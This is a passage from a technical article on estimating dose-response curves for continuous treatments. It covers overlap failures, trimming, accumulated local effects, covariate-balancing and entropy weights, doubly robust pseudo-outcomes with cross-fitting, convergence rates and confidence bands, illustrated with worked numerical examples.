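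Brockschmidt and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 17 covariates, five of which were confounders. Those five consistently ranked highest across ten runs. In data from a randomized HIV trial, where no confounding should exist, all the shares were close to zero. In a study of 5,735 intensive-care patients, the method identified a score for the severity of acute illness among the confounders and gave the patient's identification number a share close to zero. Computing exact shares requires an estimate for every possible set of covariates, which took seven and a half hours for 11 covariates. An approximation took 27 minutes.

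Adjusting for an additional confounder can also make an estimate worse if others are still left out, because the biases from omitted confounders can cancel. Brockschmidt and colleagues construct a case with two confounders in which the unadjusted comparison is exactly right. Adjusting for both also gives the right answer, but adjusting for only one gives a bias of 0.10 or 0.33, depending on which.

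The shares are reliable only if the full list of covariates includes every confounder, because a hidden confounder biases the reference estimate and its effect is missing from the total. The method also assumes that every covariate precedes the feature. In the earlier example, adjusting for the mediator M would change the slope from 3 to 1, and the calculation would attribute the difference to confounding by M, even though 3 was the correct slope.

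## Overlap and the range of the curve

An analyst who has measured every confounder may still be unable to estimate the whole curve. Finding μ(14) requires the mean outcome at 14 milligrams for every kind of patient, and some kinds may never receive that dose. Overlap at t means that r(t, x) is positive for every x that occurs in the population. Singh and colleagues require overlap at every feature value, but estimating a single point μ(t) requires it only at t. Overlap can therefore hold on one part of the curve and fail on another.

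### A feature that follows its covariate

Let X be uniform between 0 and 10, and let T = X + U, where U is independent of everything else and uniform between −1 and 1. The score r(t, x) is 0.5 if t and x differ by less than 1, and zero otherwise. Only units with X between 4 and 6, which are 20% of the population, can have T = 5, so estimating μ(5) requires extrapolating to the other 80%. The extrapolated share is at least 80% at every value of t, and it is 90% at t = 0.

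Suppose the outcome is Y = X, so T has no effect and the true curve is flat at 5. The data are equally compatible with any response of the form

E[Y(t) | X = x] = x + c × max(0, |t − x| − 1)

The second term is zero wherever there are data, so no sample, however large, can determine c. At t = 5 that term averages 1.6c over the population, so μ(5) is 5 if c = 0, 6.6 if c = 1 and 3.4 if c = −1. If the analyst knows only that outcomes lie between 0 and 10, μ(5) could be anywhere from 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 1 to 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.

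The two-step score method does not reveal this problem. Every unit's received score is 0.5, so the score is constant in the regression and the fitted function is β = t. For t between 1 and 9, the estimated curve is therefore t, the same as the unadjusted curve. The problem is visible in the level-specific scores, 80% of which are zero at t = 5. But an analyst who fits a normal score model will not see those zeros, because a normal density is positive everywhere. The model then implies overlap whether or not it exists, and the estimated curve is still t.

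### Three kinds of gap

Bao and Schomaker (2025), in *Feasible Dose–Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations*, distinguish structural gaps, where some units could never have a given feature value, from practical ones, where they could but the data contain no such case. Their example is a trial of children with HIV in Zambia and Uganda, where the feature is the blood concentration of the drug efavirenz. A child whose body clears the drug slowly may be unable to reach a very low concentration on any acceptable dose, and one who clears it quickly might need an unsafe dose to reach a high concentration. Zhang, Chen and Giessing (2024), in *Nonparametric Inference on Dose-Response Curves Without the Positivity Condition*, describe another kind of structural gap, which occurs with air pollution. Pollution varies between regions but hardly at all within a small area,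 so when location is a covariate, people with the same covariate values have nearly the same exposure.

More data can fill a gap that arose by chance, but not a structural one. If a sample of 1,000 patients includes ten of a rare kind, each with a 5% chance of a dose within half a milligram of 14 mg, the probability that none of the ten has such a dose is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In a sample of 10,000 with a hundred such patients, the probability is about 0.6%.

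In the third case, which is harder to notice, the density is positive for every unit but comes arbitrarily close to zero for some of them. Overlap then holds as defined above, but the estimate can still be extremely imprecise.

### Why a positive density is not enough

The reason is the variance. Suppose an analyst estimates μ(t) from the units whose feature value is within a small distance h of t, and the outcomes of similar units have variance σ².

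1. A group with covariates x that makes up a share p of a sample of n has about 2h × r(t, x) × np members close enough to t.
2. The mean outcome of those members has variance σ² / (2h × r(t, x) × np).
3. The group's mean enters the population average with weight p, so it adds p² times this amount, or σ²p / (2nh × r(t, x)).
4. Summing over all the groups gives a variance of σ² / (2nh) × E[1/r(t, X)].

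Colangelo and Lee (2020), in *Double Debiased Machine Learning Nonparametric Inference with Continuous Treatments*, prove a general version of this result for an estimator that uses both an outcome model and a score model. The leading term of the estimator's variance is proportional to E[var(Y | T = t, X) / r(t, X)]. Their theorem assumes that the score stays above some positive constant, which is stronger than assuming it is positive.

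If the feature were independent of the covariates, every unit's score at t would equal the marginal density f(t), and E[1/r(t, X)] would equal 1/f(t), its lowest possible value for a given f(t). The two patients from the earlier examples show how it can rise above this minimum. Suppose half the population is like patient A, with doses centred on 10 milligrams, and half is like patient B, with doses centred on 18. Both distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 4.

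| Dose | Score of A | Score of B | E[1/r(t, X)] | Variance compared with random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 mg | 0.060 | 0.060 | 17 | 1.0 times |
| 10 mg | 0.100 | 0.013 | 42 | 2.4 times |
| 6 mg | 0.060 | 0.001 | 460 | 14 times |
| 2 mg | 0.013 | 0.00003 | 15,000 | 101 times |

The last column compares the variance with that of an experiment with the same overall distribution of doses, assigned at random. Overlap holds at 2 milligrams, but the observational study would need about a hundred times as many patients to match the experiment's variance at that dose.

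In Hirano and Imbens's exponential example, the variance term is infinite. The score is r(t, x) = x exp(−tx), which is positive for every x above 0, and the density of X is exp(−x). Therefore

E[1/r(t, X)] = ∫ [exp(tx) / x] exp(−x) dx = ∫ exp((t − 1)x) / x dx

The integral runs from zero to infinity, and near zero the integrand behaves like 1/x, which makes the term infinite at every t. When t is 1 or more, the integral also diverges at large x. At t = 1 the integrand is exactly 1/x, so each tenfold step towards zero adds 2.3 to the integral, although it covers ever fewer units. Units with X between 0.1 and 1 are 54% of the population, those between 0.01 and 0.1 are 9%, and those between 0.001 and 0.01 are 0.9%. The rarer groups contribute as much because units with a tiny X typically have an enormous T and almost never have one near 1.

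The curve in this example still exists, and we could recover it with unlimited data. But the usual variance formula no longer applies, and Colangelo and Lee expect that estimates may converge more slowly when scores can approach zero. An analyst who knew that β(t, r) = t + r could avoid the problem by fitting that formula to data from the whole range. The precision would then come from assuming the formula, so the estimates would be precise but wrong if the formula were wrong.

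### Measuring the gap

The score is a density, so it depends on the feature's unit of measurement, and no single cut-off, such as 0.001, can tell analysts in every study which feature values are unsupported for a given unit. Bao and Schomaker instead find, for each unit, the highest-density region containing 95% of the feature's conditional distribution. This region runs from 2.2 to 17.8 milligrams for patient A and from 10.2 to 25.8 milligrams for patient B. Their non-overlap ratio at t is the share of the population whose region excludes t. If half the population is like A and half is like B, the ratio is zero between 10.2 and 17.8 milligrams and one half just outside that range.

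Among 83 children with complete data in the HIV trial, the ratio was close to zero for concentrations between about 1 and 3.5 milligrams per litre and rose outside that range. The researchers wanted the curve from 0 to 6, so the data support less than half of it well. The ratio's accuracy depends on the fitted score model, which cannot be estimated precisely from 83 children, and choosing 90% or 99% instead of 95% moves the boundaries.

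### Extrapolation in partial dependence plots

Partial dependence averages a model's predictions over the same combinations of t and x that overlap requires to be possible. In the uniform example, computing it at t = 5 means setting T to 5 in every row, and 80% of the rows then contain a combination that never occurs. The model still makes predictions for those rows, just as the random forest in Parr and Wilson's simulation predicted body weights for pregnant men.

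*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) shows that a model can predict very well and still give a misleading partial dependence plot. The simulated data had 200 rows and two nearly identical inputs. The outcome was the first input plus the square of the second, with some noise. Neural networks fitted to such data had a cross-validated R² between 0.965 and 0.975, about as high as the noise allowed. Yet over 50 repetitions, many of the plots were too inaccurate to be useful. Cross-validation could not detect this because it tests predictions only where there are data.

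Someone can exploit the same gap to make a plot misleading. In *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024) altered models only for combinations of inputs that real data are unlikely to contain. Nearly all predictions for real cases stayed the same, but the partial dependence plots became almost flat. This worked for driver's age and vehicle value in French motor insurance data, and for age and race in data on reoffending among people screened in Florida. In a simulation, correlations of only 0.3 between the inputs were enough. A flat plot is therefore weak evidence that a model treats people alike. This matters because insurers who use tree-based models are expected, under guidance for American insurance regulators, to supply plots of this general kind.

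### Changing the population or the intervention

An analyst who cannot answer the original question with the data can ask a narrower one. The table shows the results of several options for the uniform example. In the second column T has no effect, and in the third each unit of T adds one to the outcome. The slopes are for t between 1 and 9, except in the fourth row.

| Method | Slope if Y = X | Slope if Y = T + X |
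|---|---|---|
| True average response curve | 0 | 1 |
| Unadjusted curve | 1 | 2 |
| Trimming separately at each t | 1 | 2 |
| Trimming to one fixed group (t from 4.5 to 5.5) | 0 | 1 |
| Moving each unit to its nearest possible value | 0 | 0.2 |
| Average slope | 0 | 1 |
| Accumulated average slopes | 0 | 1 |

**Shortening the range** changes the question least. The curve still describes the whole population, but only at values with good overlap, such as 1 to 3.5 milligrams per litre in the HIV data. This option is not in the table because no value of t in the uniform example has full overlap.

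**Trimming** removes the units with low scores. Branson, Kennedy and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Effect Estimation after Propensity Score Trimming with Continuous Treatments*, study the mean of Y(t) among units whose score at t exceeds a threshold. Each point on the trimmed curve is a causal mean for the units that remain, but different units remain at different values of t. In the uniform example, the remaining units have X between 4 and 6 at t = 5 and between 6 and 8 at t = 7. If Y = X, the trimmed curve rises from 5 to 7 between those two values even though T has no effect on Y, so trimming has restored all the confounding that the adjustment was meant to remove. Branson and colleagues warn that the change of population makes trimmed effects hard to interpret, and they recommend examining how the population changes with t. Their results also require the score model to be fairly accurate,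 because that model determines which units remain.

Colangelo and Lee suggest keeping only the units whose score is high enough at every value in the chosen range. Differences along the curve are then causal effects for that fixed group. However, the group can be small. In the uniform example, a range from 4.5 to 5.5 leaves only the units with X between 4.5 and 5.5, a tenth of the population, and a range wider than 2 leaves nobody.

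**Moving each unit to its nearest possible value** keeps every unit in the analysis but changes the intervention. Bao and Schomaker call the result a feasible dose–response curve. For each child, the curve uses the target concentration if the child can realistically reach it, and otherwise the nearest one the child can reach. When T has no effect the curve is correctly flat, so this approach avoids the confounding that trimming can bring back. But it understates how strongly the outcome responds to the feature. In the table its slope is 0.2 instead of 1, because a small increase in the target changes the value for only a fifth of the units. If a feasible curve levels off at high concentrations, the drug may have no further effect, or it may only be that few children can reach those concentrations.

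In simulations with 1,000 units, estimates of the feasible curve had less error than estimates of the standard curve where overlap was poor, especially when the outcome model had the wrong shape. The trimmed curve was unstable. The simulations compared each estimate with its own target, so they show that the feasible curve is easier to estimate but don't establish that it is the right curve to estimate.

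An earlier proposal, the weighted curve, multiplies the mean outcome of each poorly supported group by r(t, x)/f(t). Applying that weight to every group would give the unadjusted curve, so the method replaces a causal mean with an association wherever overlap is poor.

### Average slopes and small shifts

Another option is the average slope, which the earlier analysis of family income and college enrolment used to measure the effect of a very small increase in everyone's feature value. It is also called the average partial effect:

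θ = E[ slope of E[Y | T = t, X] in t, evaluated at each unit's own T ]

The calculation needs data only near each unit's actual value, so it works in the uniform example, even though estimating any point on the curve there requires extrapolation.

*Average Partial Effect Estimation Using Double Machine Learning* (Klyne and Shah, 2023) describes θ as the average slope of the partial dependence plot. That is true if the slope is the same at all covariate values, but not in general. If the outcome in the uniform example is T²X, a unit's slope is 2TX, which averages 66.7 over the actual units. The partial dependence plot pairs each value of T with every unit's X, so its slope averages 2 × 5 × 5 = 50.

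A single average slope also doesn't show the shape of the curve. If the outcome were (T − 5)², the average slope would be zero, because the negative slopes below 5 cancel the positive ones above it. In *Doubly Robust Inference on Causal Derivative Effects for Continuous Treatments*, Zhang and Chen (2025) give this as a reason to estimate the slope at each value of t separately.

Slopes are also harder to estimate than levels. A random forest's predictions are flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps, so their slope is useless even when the predictions are good. Klyne and Shah therefore smooth the fitted function before taking its slope.

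A shift of a definite size, such as half a unit for everyone, is easier to picture than an infinitesimal one, but it needs more overlap. In the uniform example, 95% of units could have a value 0.1 higher than their own, and 75% could have one 0.5 higher. A common solution is to leave the remaining units unchanged. Rules that do this are known as modified treatment policies, and they are most useful when someone might adopt them. Bao and Schomaker point out that a doctor who wants to know which concentration still suppresses the virus needs the curve. The effect of a small shift does not provide it.

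### Accumulated local effects

Adding up local slopes can produce a whole curve again. Apley introduced accumulated local effects, or ALE, as an alternative to partial dependence for fitted models:

ALE(t) = ∫ E[ ∂f̂(s, X)/∂s | T = s ] ds − constant

The integral runs from the lowest feature value up to t. To estimate it, an analyst works as follows:

1. Divide the range of the feature into intervals with equal numbers of rows. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), a recent application to survival predictions, uses 20.
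2. For each row, run the model twice, with the feature set to the upper and then the lower end of the row's own interval and the other inputs unchanged. Subtract the second prediction from the first.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the one containing t.
5. Subtract a constant so that the curve averages zero over the data.

ALE moves each row no further than the ends of its own interval, so the model hardly has to extrapolate. It needs two predictions per row, whereas partial dependence on a grid of 50 values needs 50. In Apley's simulation with neural networks, the ALE curves were close to the true effects in all 50 repetitions. ALE resembles StratPD but calculates slopes from predictions instead of recorded outcomes.

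ALE removes confounding by subtracting two predictions for the same row. In the uniform example with f̂ = x, both predictions are x, so every difference is zero and the curve is flat. A trimmed curve averages the level of the outcome over a group that changes with t, so differences between the groups enter the curve. ALE averages only slopes over such a group, so the change of group matters only if the slopes depend on the covariates.

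When they do, ALE and μ(t) differ. If f̂ = tx, the average response curve is 5t, with a slope of 5 everywhere. The ALE slope at t is the mean of X among units with T = t, which is t itself. The ALE curve therefore rises by 1.5 between t = 1 and t = 2 and by 8.5 between t = 8 and t = 9, while the true average rises by 5 over each interval. The ALE curve describes how the model responds for the units found at each value, but it does not give the mean outcome if everyone had the value t. Apley discusses a similar product of two correlated inputs, for which partial dependence is flat and ALE is U-shaped, and argues against interpreting either curve alone when the interaction is this strong.

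Zhao gives ALE a causal interpretation. For a binary feature T, the ALE difference is E[f̂(1, X) − f̂(0, X) | T = 0], which has the same form as a natural direct effect. If the feature affects the other inputs, this is the average change in the prediction when T changes from 0 to 1 and those inputs keep the values they would have had at T = 0. The interpretation requires that nothing confounds the feature with the other inputs. Access to the model does not guarantee this, because confounding depends on how the inputs arise.

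The same idea can recover a curve for real outcomes without overlap. Zhang and colleagues assume that the feature and the covariates have separate, additive effects:

Y(t) = m(t) + η(X) + noise

The slope at t is then the same for everyone, so it can be estimated from the units with values near t. Their method starts from each unit's recorded outcome, adds up the slopes from that unit's feature value to t, and averages the results across units. In their simulation, T stays within 0.3 of a sine wave in X, so most combinations of T and X are empty. With 2,000 units, ordinary regression adjustment was very unstable at some feature values, while the curve built from slopes stayed close to the true one.

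Zhang and Chen extend this approach to estimators that weight by the score and show that the conventional versions fail without overlap. In the uniform example with Y = X, weighting each unit near t = 5 by the inverse of its score gives 0.2 × 5 = 1 instead of 5, because the missing 80% of the population counts as zero. Zhang and Chen's corrected versions also need the additive assumption.

That assumption replaces the missing data, and we cannot confirm it from the data where overlap fails. In the first example of this section, every value of c fits the observed outcomes equally well. The accumulated curve is flat at 5 for every value of c, but this curve is correct only if c = 0.

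## Weighting by the score and doubly robust estimation

The two-step method uses the score in a regression. An analyst can instead use the score to weight the observations, so that units whose feature value is unusual for their covariates count for more. The analyst can also combine the weights with an outcome model so that only one of the two models, the score model or the outcome model, has to be right.

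### The stabilized weight

The simplest choice is the inverse of the received score, 1/R. With a continuous feature, this weight averages to the length of the feature's range, which may be infinite. The stabilized weight avoids the problem by including the feature's marginal density f(T):

w(T, X) = f(T) / r(T, X)

In the first hospital example, each dose has a marginal probability of 0.5. A severe patient on the high dose gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and a mild one gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The 400 severe patients then count as 250, and the 100 mild ones also count as 250. The weighted mean stay for the high dose is 20 days, the correct value.

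The weight makes the feature independent of the covariates:

1. Let p(x) be the density of the covariates. The joint density of T and X is then r(t, x) p(x).
2. Weighting multiplies this density by f(t)/r(t, x), which leaves f(t) p(x).
3. This is a function of t times a function of x, so T and X are independent in the weighted data. Each also keeps its original distribution, and the average weight is 1.

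After weighting, the units with T = t have the same mix of covariates as the whole population. Under unconfoundedness, their weighted mean outcome is therefore μ(t). Bonvini and Kennedy (2022), in *Fast convergence rates for dose-response estimation*, write this as

μ(t) = E[w(t, X) Y | T = t]

The analyst can estimate the curve with a weighted regression of the outcome on the feature, for example with terms in T and T². The regression can leave out the covariates because the weights already adjust for them. If the shape of the curve is unknown, a kernel smoother assumes less. At each t, it averages the weighted outcomes of units with nearby feature values and gives the closest units the most influence. f(T) hardly changes within a narrow range, so a smoother that divides by the total weight gives nearly the same curve with weights of 1/R as with the stabilized weights f(T)/R. Stabilization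 matters more for a regression over the whole range.

### How one unit can dominate

In Hirano and Imbens's exponential example, the score is x exp(−tx) and the marginal density is f(t) = 1/(1 + t)². The stabilized weight is therefore

w(t, x) = exp(tx) / [x(1 + t)²]

A unit with t = 1 and x = 1 has a weight of e/4, or about 0.68. One with t = 2 and x = 3 has a weight of e⁶/27, or about 15.

The second weight is large because such units are rare. About 5% of the population have X above 3, but only 0.12% of the units with T = 2 do. Those few have to represent the whole 5%, so their weights average about 40.

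A sample of 1,000 contains about 22 units with T between 1.9 and 2.1. In most such samples, none of these units has X above 3, and the estimate then leaves out a twentieth of the population. If one of the 22 has X = 3 and the others each have a weight of 0.7, the median at T = 2, that one unit has half the total weight. Raising its outcome by one point would raise the estimate of μ(2) by half a point. The weighted mean of the 22 outcomes is then about as precise as an unweighted mean of four.

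Capping the largest weights makes the estimate more stable, but the weighted data are then no longer balanced.

These weights come from the true score, and errors in the score model can make them much worse. With a normal score model, the inverse score grows with the exponential of half the squared distance, in standard deviations, between a unit's feature value and its predicted value. For a unit 3 standard deviations from its prediction, this factor is exp(4.5), or about 90. If the model wrongly puts the prediction half a standard deviation farther away, the factor is exp(6.125), or about 457, which makes the weight about five times as large.

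### Choosing weights that balance the covariates

An analyst usually fits the score model by maximum likelihood, which looks for the parameters that best explain the feature values. Nothing in that criterion requires the resulting weights to balance the covariates. Fong, Hazlett and Imai (2018), in *Covariate Balancing Propensity Score for a Continuous Treatment*, keep the normal model but choose its coefficients differently. After centring the feature and the covariates, they require

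weighted average of T × Xₖ = 0, for every covariate Xₖ

This makes the feature uncorrelated with each covariate in the weighted sample. Each coefficient has one equation, and a further equation sets the variance.

A nonparametric version skips the score model and searches for the weights directly. The weights must be positive, average 1, leave the means of the feature and the covariates unchanged, and remove the correlations between the feature and the covariates. The method uses a likelihood criterion to choose among the sets of weights that meet these conditions. With many covariates or strong confounding, the search often fails, so the software allows small correlations but penalizes them.

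Fong and colleagues applied their method to political advertising in 16,265 American zip codes in states where the presidential race was not competitive. The number of advertisements per zip code still ranged from 0 to 22,380, because media markets cross state borders. The original study split the zip codes at 1,000 advertisements and matched the two groups. Fong and colleagues kept the full range and estimated the effect of 1,000 advertisements on campaign contributions. The F statistic in the table comes from a regression of advertising on all the covariates, so a value near zero means little linear association remains.

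| Method | F statistic | Estimated effect (dollars) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 29.3 | – | – |
| Matching on the two groups | 38.3 | 6,800 | 3,556 to 10,043 |
| Maximum likelihood weights | 215.3 | 477 | −345 to 17,532 |
| Weights from boosted trees | 2.6 | 11,162 | 6,105 to 16,095 |
| Balancing score | below 0.001 | 4,935 | −1,032 to 13,989 |
| Nonparametric version | 0.4 | 6,518 | −415 to 13,840 |

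The maximum likelihood weights made the imbalance far worse than it was without adjustment. For example, they raised the correlation between advertising and population density from 0.09 to 0.41 in absolute value. About 12% of the zip codes had no advertisements, so a normal distribution fitted the data poorly even after a transformation. The two balancing methods removed a source of bias by nearly eliminating the correlations, but their intervals for the effect include zero, so it remains unclear whether the advertisements raised contributions.

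Entropy balancing imposes similar constraints but looks for the weights closest to equal ones. Tübbicke (2020), in *Entropy Balancing for Continuous Treatments*, minimizes

Σ wᵢ ln(wᵢ / qᵢ)

where the qᵢ are starting weights, normally 1/n for each of the n units. The new weights must sum to 1, preserve the means of the feature and the covariates, and make the weighted correlations zero. The solution has the form

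wᵢ ∝ qᵢ exp(γ₀Tᵢ + γ₁·Xᵢ + γ₂·TᵢXᵢ)

so every weight is automatically positive. With K covariates, the computer has to find only 2K + 1 numbers, however many units there are. The problem is convex, which means that it has a single best solution whenever the constraints are compatible. If some weights are still too large, Tübbicke suggests truncating them and running the procedure again with the truncated weights as the starting point. In the hospital, entropy balancing reproduces the stabilized weights of 0.625 and 2.5, up to a common factor, because the constraints determine the size of all four groups.

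### What the balancing constraints leave out

Zero correlation is enough when the outcome is linear in the feature and the covariates. If Y = a + bT + cX + noise, the weighted covariance of Y with T is b times the variance of T plus c times the covariance of X with T. The constraint makes the last term zero, so a weighted regression of Y on T has the correct slope b.

Estimating a curve requires more than this. Suppose mildly ill patients' doses have a mean of 10 milligrams and a standard deviation of 1, while severely ill patients' doses have the same mean but a standard deviation of 4. Half the patients are severely ill, and the mean stay is again 10 days for mild cases and 30 for severe ones. The drug has no effect, so the true curve is flat at 20 days.

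| Dose | Share of severe cases | Unadjusted mean stay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mg | 20% | 14 days |
| 12 mg | 62% | 22 days |
| 16 mg | nearly 100% | 30 days |

The correlation between dose and severity is zero because both groups have the same mean dose, so equal weights satisfy every constraint. Apart from chance variation in the sample, both the balancing score and entropy balancing leave the data unchanged, and the estimated curve is still U-shaped. Analysts often add squares of the covariates to the list, as Fong and colleagues did, but this adds no new constraint for a yes-or-no covariate, whose square is the covariate itself. In this example, the missing constraint involves the square of the dose.

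A method that Sengupta and Imai published in October 2026 would detect this imbalance. It divides the feature's range into intervals and balances analyst-chosen functions of the covariates separately within each one. It estimates the mean outcome under a chosen distribution of feature values, which may differ between kinds of unit. If that distribution is the same for everyone, the weighted share of severe cases has to be one half near 12 milligrams as well as near 10. The method assumes that the outcome changes continuously with the feature, so that units in the same narrow interval have nearly the same response. Small intervals may contain too few units to balance exactly, so the method permits some imbalance. Sengupta and Imai prove that the estimator is more precise than weighting by the true score when outcomes are equally variable for all units. The true score balances the covariates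 only on average over many samples, whereas fitted weights also correct chance imbalances in the particular sample.

Balancing scores can also be used when the feature is measured more than once. *Living forwards or understanding backwards?* (2026) applies them to patients followed over time, with a separate score at each visit. Each patient's final weight is the product of the weights from all the visits, so several moderately large weights can produce a very large one.

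### A pseudo-outcome with two chances to be right

Let m(t, x) be an outcome model that uses the covariates themselves, and let M(t) = E[m(t, X)] be its partial dependence. Errors in the outcome model carry over to M(t), just as errors in the score model carry over to a weighted curve.

Kennedy, Ma and colleagues (2015), in *Nonparametric methods for doubly robust estimation of continuous treatment effects*, combine the two models by replacing each recorded outcome with a pseudo-outcome:

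ξ = w(T, X) × [Y − m(T, X)] + M(T)

The second term is the outcome model's estimate of the curve at the unit's own feature value. The first term corrects that estimate using the model's prediction error for this unit, multiplied by the stabilized weight. The procedure is as follows:

1. Fit the outcome model and the score model, with any suitable method.
2. Compute ξ for every unit. The marginal density in the weight is the average of the fitted score at the unit's feature value over everyone's covariates.
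3. Smooth ξ against T. Kennedy and colleagues use local linear regression, which fits a straight line to the points near t and takes its height at t as the estimate.

To see why one correct model suffices, let m̂ and ŵ be the fitted versions of m and w, which may be wrong.

1. Among units with T = t, the density of the covariates is r(t, x) p(x)/f(t), which equals p(x)/w(t, x).
2. The correction term therefore has a mean of E[(ŵ/w)(m − m̂)] at T = t, where E averages over the whole population's covariates and each function takes its value at t.
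3. The fitted M(t) is E[m̂], which under unconfoundedness equals μ(t) − E[m − m̂].
4. Adding the two gives

E[ξ | T = t] = μ(t) + E[(ŵ/w − 1)(m − m̂)]

The error is an average over units of the product of two factors. The first factor is zero for every unit if the score model is correct, and the second is zero for every unit if the outcome model is correct, so the error is zero if either model is correct. Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust.

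In the hospital example, the true mean stay at the high dose is 20 days, and the score is the probability of receiving that dose.

| Outcome model predicts (severe, mild) | Score model gives (severe, mild) | Mean pseudo-outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 20 (wrong) | 0.8, 0.2 (correct) | 20.0 |
| 30, 10 (correct) | 0.5, 0.5 (wrong) | 20.0 |
| 20, 20 (wrong) | 0.5, 0.5 (wrong) | 26.0 |
| 28, 10 (slightly wrong) | 0.7, 0.3 (slightly wrong) | 20.1 |

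In the third row both models ignore severity, so the estimate is the unadjusted mean. The fourth row is more realistic because neither model is exactly right. The outcome model alone gives 19.0 days and the weighted mean alone gives 22.6, but the combined estimate is off by only 0.1 days.

The product is not always smaller than the errors that go into it. Suppose the score model gives mild patients a 5% chance of the high dose instead of 20%, and severe patients 95%. The weight for mild patients is then four times too large, so ŵ/w − 1 equals 3. Suppose the outcome model also predicts 8 days for mild patients instead of 10, but is right about severe ones. The outcome model alone gives an estimate of 19 days, one day below the true value of 20, while the doubly robust estimate is 23, three days above it. Extreme weights can also push the estimate outside the possible range, for example to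 a probability above 1, and Kennedy and colleagues describe a more complicated version that prevents this. Double robustness doesn't help with a hidden confounder, because both models use the same covariates.

They applied the method to 2,976 American hospitals. The feature was nursing hours per patient day, and the outcome was whether Medicare had penalized the hospital for excess readmissions. Both models combined several machine-learning methods, and the covariates included hospital size, location and patients' socioeconomic status. The estimated chance of a penalty was about 73% for staffing below 5 hours and fell to roughly 60% at 11 hours. An earlier analysis of the same data had compared only higher with lower staffing, so it could not show where the decline began. The outcome model alone and the weights alone gave similar curves, which is reassuring about the models.

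Colangelo and Lee use a closely related formula:

μ(t) ≈ average over all units of { m(t, X) + K(T − t) × [Y − m(t, X)] / r(t, X) }

The kernel K is large for units with T close to t and zero or nearly zero for distant ones. This version evaluates both models at the chosen value t, so it uses the level-specific score. The pseudo-outcome uses the received score, and t is chosen later, in the smoothing step. Bonvini and Kennedy prefer the pseudo-outcome when the curve is smoother than the score, because the smoothing step can take advantage of the curve's smoothness. *Automatic Double Machine Learning for Continuous Treatment Effects* (2021) estimates the correction term directly instead of fitting a density and dividing by it.

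### Cross-fitting

A flexible outcome model can fit its own training data too closely. In the extreme case it memorizes every recorded outcome, so that every prediction error is zero. The correction term then vanishes, and the estimate is the outcome model's own curve, errors included. Cross-fitting prevents this by computing each unit's pseudo-outcome from models that have never seen that unit:

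1. Divide the data at random into several parts, such as five.
2. Set one part aside and fit both models to the other four.
3. Use these models to compute the pseudo-outcomes in the part set aside.
4. Repeat until every part has had its turn.
5. Smooth the pseudo-outcomes within each part and average the resulting curves, or pool them and smooth once.

Every unit is used both to fit the models and to estimate the final curve, but its contribution to the curve comes from models fitted without it. Kennedy and colleagues did not split the data in this way, so their theory has to restrict how complex the fitted models can be. With cross-fitting, the theory mainly requires the models to be accurate enough, a condition that random forests and neural networks can meet more easily. Economists call the combination of a doubly robust formula and cross-fitting "double machine learning", and Colangelo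 and Lee developed it for continuous features.

### Why a curve needs more data than an average

With a two-valued feature, the error in an estimated average effect typically shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), where n is the sample size, so four times as much data halves the error. A curve is harder to estimate because few units have feature values close to any particular t.

If the smoother uses units within a distance h of t, the variance is proportional to 1/(nh), as in the earlier calculation for weak overlap, and the random error to 1/√(nh). Widening the range reduces this error but introduces bias wherever the curve bends. If μ(t) = t², for example, the average of the curve between t − h and t + h is t² + h²/3, which is too high by h²/3. The total error is therefore roughly

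1/√(nh) + h²

The two terms shrink at the same rate when h is proportional to n^(−1/5), and the error is then proportional to n^(−2/5). If the curve is less smooth, the bias shrinks more slowly as h falls, so the error shrinks even more slowly as n grows.

| Target | Error proportional to | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed for a tenth of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of a two-valued feature | n^(−1/2) | 4 times | 100 times |
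| Curve whose slope changes gradually | n^(−2/5) | 5.7 times | 316 times |
| Curve with a limited slope but possible kinks | n^(−1/3) | 8 times | 1,000 times |

Bonvini and Kennedy point out that these limits would apply even in a randomized experiment in which the analyst knew the weights exactly, so confounding is not the cause. An analyst who assumes that the curve is a straight line can recover the faster rate, because every unit then helps to estimate the line's slope and intercept. But the estimate will be biased if the true curve bends.

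The slower rate makes the two models' errors easier to tolerate, because they enter the estimate as a product that only has to be small compared with n^(−2/5). It is enough for each model's error to shrink faster than n^(−1/5), whereas the usual requirement for a single average is n^(−1/4). A more accurate model can also compensate for a less accurate one, as in Kennedy and colleagues' example of a score model with an error of n^(−2/5) and an outcome model with an error of n^(−1/10). With 10,000 units, and ignoring constants, these errors are 0.025 and 0.40. Their product is 0.01, which is less than the smoothing error of 0.025 even though the outcome model's error is still large.

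When the product is still too large, further corrections can reduce it. Bonvini and Kennedy construct an estimator with such corrections that converges faster than any other they know of, if the score and the outcome model are smooth enough. They have not proved that it is the best possible. The pseudo-outcome method is easier to use because standard software can run both stages.

### Confidence bands for the whole curve

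Smoothing bias also complicates confidence intervals. With the best choice of h, the bias is about as large as the random error, so an ordinary interval is centred on a smoothed version of the curve. Kennedy and colleagues report intervals for that smoothed version. A smaller h would make the bias negligible, but there is little guidance on how much smaller it should be.

Doss and VandenBerg (2026), in *Adaptive confidence bands for a continuous treatment effect curve under shape constraints*, avoid the problem by restricting the curve's shape. If μ never decreases, its average over values just below t is at most μ(t), and its average over values just above t is at least μ(t). The first average, minus an allowance for random error, therefore gives a lower limit for μ(t), and the second, plus an allowance, gives an upper limit. The method computes these limits for many widths h and keeps the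 tightest. The allowances account for every t and every width at once, so in large samples the band contains the whole curve with the stated probability. A similar argument works for curves that bend in only one direction, as when a drug has diminishing returns.

The band is narrower where the curve is flat, because wide ranges cause no bias there. Its width then shrinks at the fast rate of n^(−1/2), and the analyst doesn't need to know in advance where the flat stretches are. However, the requirement on the models is stricter. Because the widest ranges don't shrink as the sample grows, the product of the two models' errors has to be small compared with n^(−1/2). In practice, both models must converge to the truth. The pseudo-outcome protects the estimate of the curve itself when one model is entirely wrong, but the bands lose this protection.

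## How accurate the estimators are in simulations

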